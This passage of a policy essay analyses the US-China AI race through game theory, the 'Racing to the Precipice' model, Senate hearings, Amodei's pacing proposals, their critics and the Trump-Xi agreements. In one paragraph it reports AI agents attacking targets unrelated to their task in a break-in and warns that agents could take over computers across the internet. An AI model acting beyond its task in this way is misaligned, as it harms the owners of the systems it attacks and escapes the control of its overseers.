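Most people who favor racing care about more than catastrophe. Suppose they think that Chinese control of safe, powerful AI would be 20% as bad as a catastrophe. If the United States stops, the expected loss is *q* × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 0.44*q*. If racing guarantees an American victory, the threshold falls to 0.25 ÷ 0.44, or 57%. But if China would still win the race 40% of the time, racing has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.31, and the threshold rises to 70%. Two people who agree about every technical danger can therefore disagree about racing if they differ on how bad Chinese control would be. An official in Beijing can do the same calculation with the countries reversed.

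### Two games with different advice

Game theorists would ask what each country prefers to do given the other's choice. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In this table the first number in each pair is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
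| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

A *stag hunt* takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Only one thing is different in the payoffs. Holding back together is now worth more to each country than racing alone:

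| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country now wants to do whatever the other does. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above 50%, and racing is better if it is below. The belief that a race is inevitable can therefore cause one. If each government is convinced that the other will race, both will race, even though each would have held back if it had trusted the other to do the same.

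In the prisoner's dilemma, that belief does no harm, because both countries would race anyway. Changing their minds about each other would not stop them, so they would need an agreement with penalties for breaking it. In the stag hunt, each country needs only good reason to believe that the other is holding back.

Whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous they think it would be to rush to win. Suppose that winning alone is worth 10 if the AI is safe and nothing if it causes a catastrophe, and that holding back together is worth 7 to each country. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, racing alone has an expected value of 8, so each country is tempted to race. If the chance is 40%, the expected value falls to 6, and each would rather hold back if the other does. Better evidence of danger could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma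 into a stag hunt even if neither country became more generous.

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article for TIME, Katja Grace of AI Impacts compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone clumsier might sprint first. The comparison is apt if the main danger is losing control of AI, which would harm the winner too, but less apt if the main danger is what the winner will do to the others.

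### How a narrow lead makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models how much safety competitors give up to win. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's AI is unsafe, every team gets a payoff of 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

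Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own level to just below *s* − *d*. Winning would then be worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore overtake only if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, and the leader's best choice is the highest level that does not tempt it:

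*s* = *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of catastrophe is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution, because the follower would rather lose to a safe AI than win with a dangerous one.

The formula partly supports keeping the United States well ahead, since a larger lead makes the leader more careful. But measures that increase the lead can also make the rival more hostile. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level would stay at 0.4.

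Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose that enmity is complete and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is a third, so the average risk rises from 50% to 67%. Teams that know they are nearly equal also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. This doesn't show that governments should withhold information from each other, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, and governments would need information to check that an agreement was working.

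### Whether coming first decides everything

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed the second assumption in his 2023 essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Electricity, cars and computers transformed the world, but the countries that developed them first didn't end up ruling the others, which soon had them too. Alexander accepted that AI could be an exception if it began to improve itself very quickly, but argued that people who expect this also have the most reason to fear that nobody will be able to control it.

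Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a decisive advantage in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to automate AI research, so that a lead of months could amount to many years of ordinary progress. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades crushed a large Iraqi army. He also thinks a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe, which is consistent with the formula above.

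Events since 2023 have strengthened part of this case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. But the follower's research would speed up too, and a country needs factories and trained soldiers to turn better software into military power. A rival with nuclear missiles on submarines would also be much harder to defeat than Iraq was. If it expected permanent defeat, it might attack the leader's data centers before the race was over.

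Alexander's reply still holds. The faster AI improves itself, the more valuable a lead becomes and the less time anyone has to notice that a new model is misaligned. Anyone who cites rapid self-improvement as a reason to race therefore has to raise the 25% in the first example as well as the value of winning.

### What senators took for granted

Legislators can treat the race as a given before they consider whether to slow it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analyzed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and named one theme of the testimony "AI is Inevitable". William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

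Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He predicted that no pause would happen because he saw a gold rush among AI companies, with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach argues that this belief kept him from considering laws to slow AI down, even though experts had asked for them.

Blumenthal still supported regulation despite his prediction. In September 2023, while the hearings were under way, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a license from an independent body. Such a body could delay a dangerous model without stopping the whole field. The hearings are therefore good evidence that senators dismissed a pause because they thought it unlikely, but weaker evidence that this led them to dismiss every kind of restraint.

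Leach also points out that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stall it. These claims are compatible if AI is unstoppable worldwide but regulation could stall it in the United States. Dally was worried about preserving the American lead, which a strict American law could end without stopping AI elsewhere. A witness who means this should say so, because the argument then depends on what China would do, which senators could investigate, rather than on the nature of technology.

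### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Amodei's September essay proposed that companies improve their models more slowly without halting. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He changed his mind about the pace because AI research accelerated and because OpenAI's models attacked targets unrelated to their task in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

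His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
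3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and rules for pacing the frontier.

Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, Amodei's answer to the objection that slowing down helps China is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) to help hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this.

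The time the United States can gain for safety work by slowing down depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed while China continues at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month and lasts a year. In that year American companies make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six extra months for safety work. If export controls also reduce China to three-quarters of its normal speed, the lead lasts two years and the gain is 12 months. With a lead of only three months, each gain is half as large.

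Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. If that is right, a slowdown that ends when China catches up would gain only three to six months in this example. To gain a year or more, the United States would need a longer lead or much stricter export controls, or China would have to slow down too. So Amodei's third step matters more than its position at the end of the list suggests.

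Slowing down would help China by narrowing the gap. That is a drawback of the plan, but the plan could still be worthwhile. The objection is decisive only if the gap closes before the extra safety work has achieved much, or if even a narrower American lead would be a disaster.

### Who should set the pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the leaders of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favorably to the September essay. Their responses committed them to little, because the steps that would slow them down still needed an agreement or a law. Even so, the responses weaken the claim that no competitor would ever consider a slower pace.

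On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei says that it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei's ideas for legislation, however, met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in the conservative magazine National Review.

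Karpf, who has long criticized the manifestos of technology executives, objects to companies setting the pace at all. He thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He expects the company to revise the proposals whenever they hinder it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He says an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fifth of an employee's pay will eventually apply for a job there, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

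Amodei had already asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and his second essay proposes a law. That answers the complaint that he wants only self-regulation, but Karpf also warned against letting the industry design its own rules. One test of a proposal is whether it includes provisions that would hurt its author. Amodei suggests a mandatory wait before a company uses a new model for AI research, which would hurt the leader most because it has the best model to use. A requirement for expensive audits would hurt the leader less than it would hurt a small competitor. Congress could adopt the first rule without the second, and Amodei's interest in the outcome would not make either rule good or bad.

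Karpf writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. Regulation does have this effect on companies under American law, but he says less about how an American rule would affect China, which is the main worry of people who want to race.

### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

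Neither government promised to slow anything down. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

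On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. The next session was due in November, but neither government appears to have announced by early December that it took place.

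In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement to CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has said how the new agreement will work. Both governments also have their own reasons to keep officers in charge of their weapons, so the agreement is weak evidence that either would give up an advantage.

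The two countries continued to compete throughout. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The consultant George Chen says in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that AI and chip controls are much harder to negotiate than farm trade. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

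The talks are evidence against the claim that China will not discuss AI risk with the United States, but they don't yet show that either country would build AI more slowly if the other did. In stag hunt terms, both governments are still racing, though they have taken steps that could make trust easier later.

### Evidence about how China would respond

American restraint could slow Chinese companies if they depend on American ones for methods and training data. Their progress after American companies stopped would be evidence of whether they do. A Chinese company that mainly copied would slow down as it ran out of things to copy, while one that was three months behind but worked independently would reach the point where the American companies stopped in three months and carry on at the same speed.

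Researchers can look for this without waiting for a complete American halt, because American companies sometimes restrict a single capability. Anthropic withheld the full cyber abilities of Claude Mythos from the public in April, and Z.ai had a model with similar abilities in less than six months. This suggests that Chinese developers did not need free access to Mythos. It is weak evidence about what would happen in a complete halt, since they could still learn from other American models and knew from Anthropic's announcement that such a model was possible.

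The Chinese government might also respond to what it thinks the United States intends. To detect this, analysts would need to compare what Beijing planned before an American decision with what it did afterwards. Timing alone can mislead. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of NVIDIA's H200 chips, the best they can buy under license, because China is building its own. American export controls probably encouraged this, but China made chip production a national goal in 2015, years before the controls on AI chips. Budgets, construction schedules and the size of planned training runs would be better evidence, although the most useful figures may be secret. The Allies had the same problem in judging the German bomb program.

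A conditional offer would test the Chinese government's intentions more directly. The United States could propose that neither country train a model above a certain size for six months, with inspectors at the largest data centers in both. If China accepted and the inspectors found that it had complied, *q* in the first example would be well below what people who favor racing assume. If China refused terms that were easy to verify and would have left it no further behind, the case for racing would be stronger. It would be stronger still if Chinese companies kept expanding their training runs during a long American slowdown that Beijing could see.

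Smaller tests are available sooner. The United States could use the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure at an American company and see whether China later reported one of its own. Anthropic's current delay is a less useful test, because six weeks at one company is too short for Beijing to notice, decide how to respond and change a training schedule.
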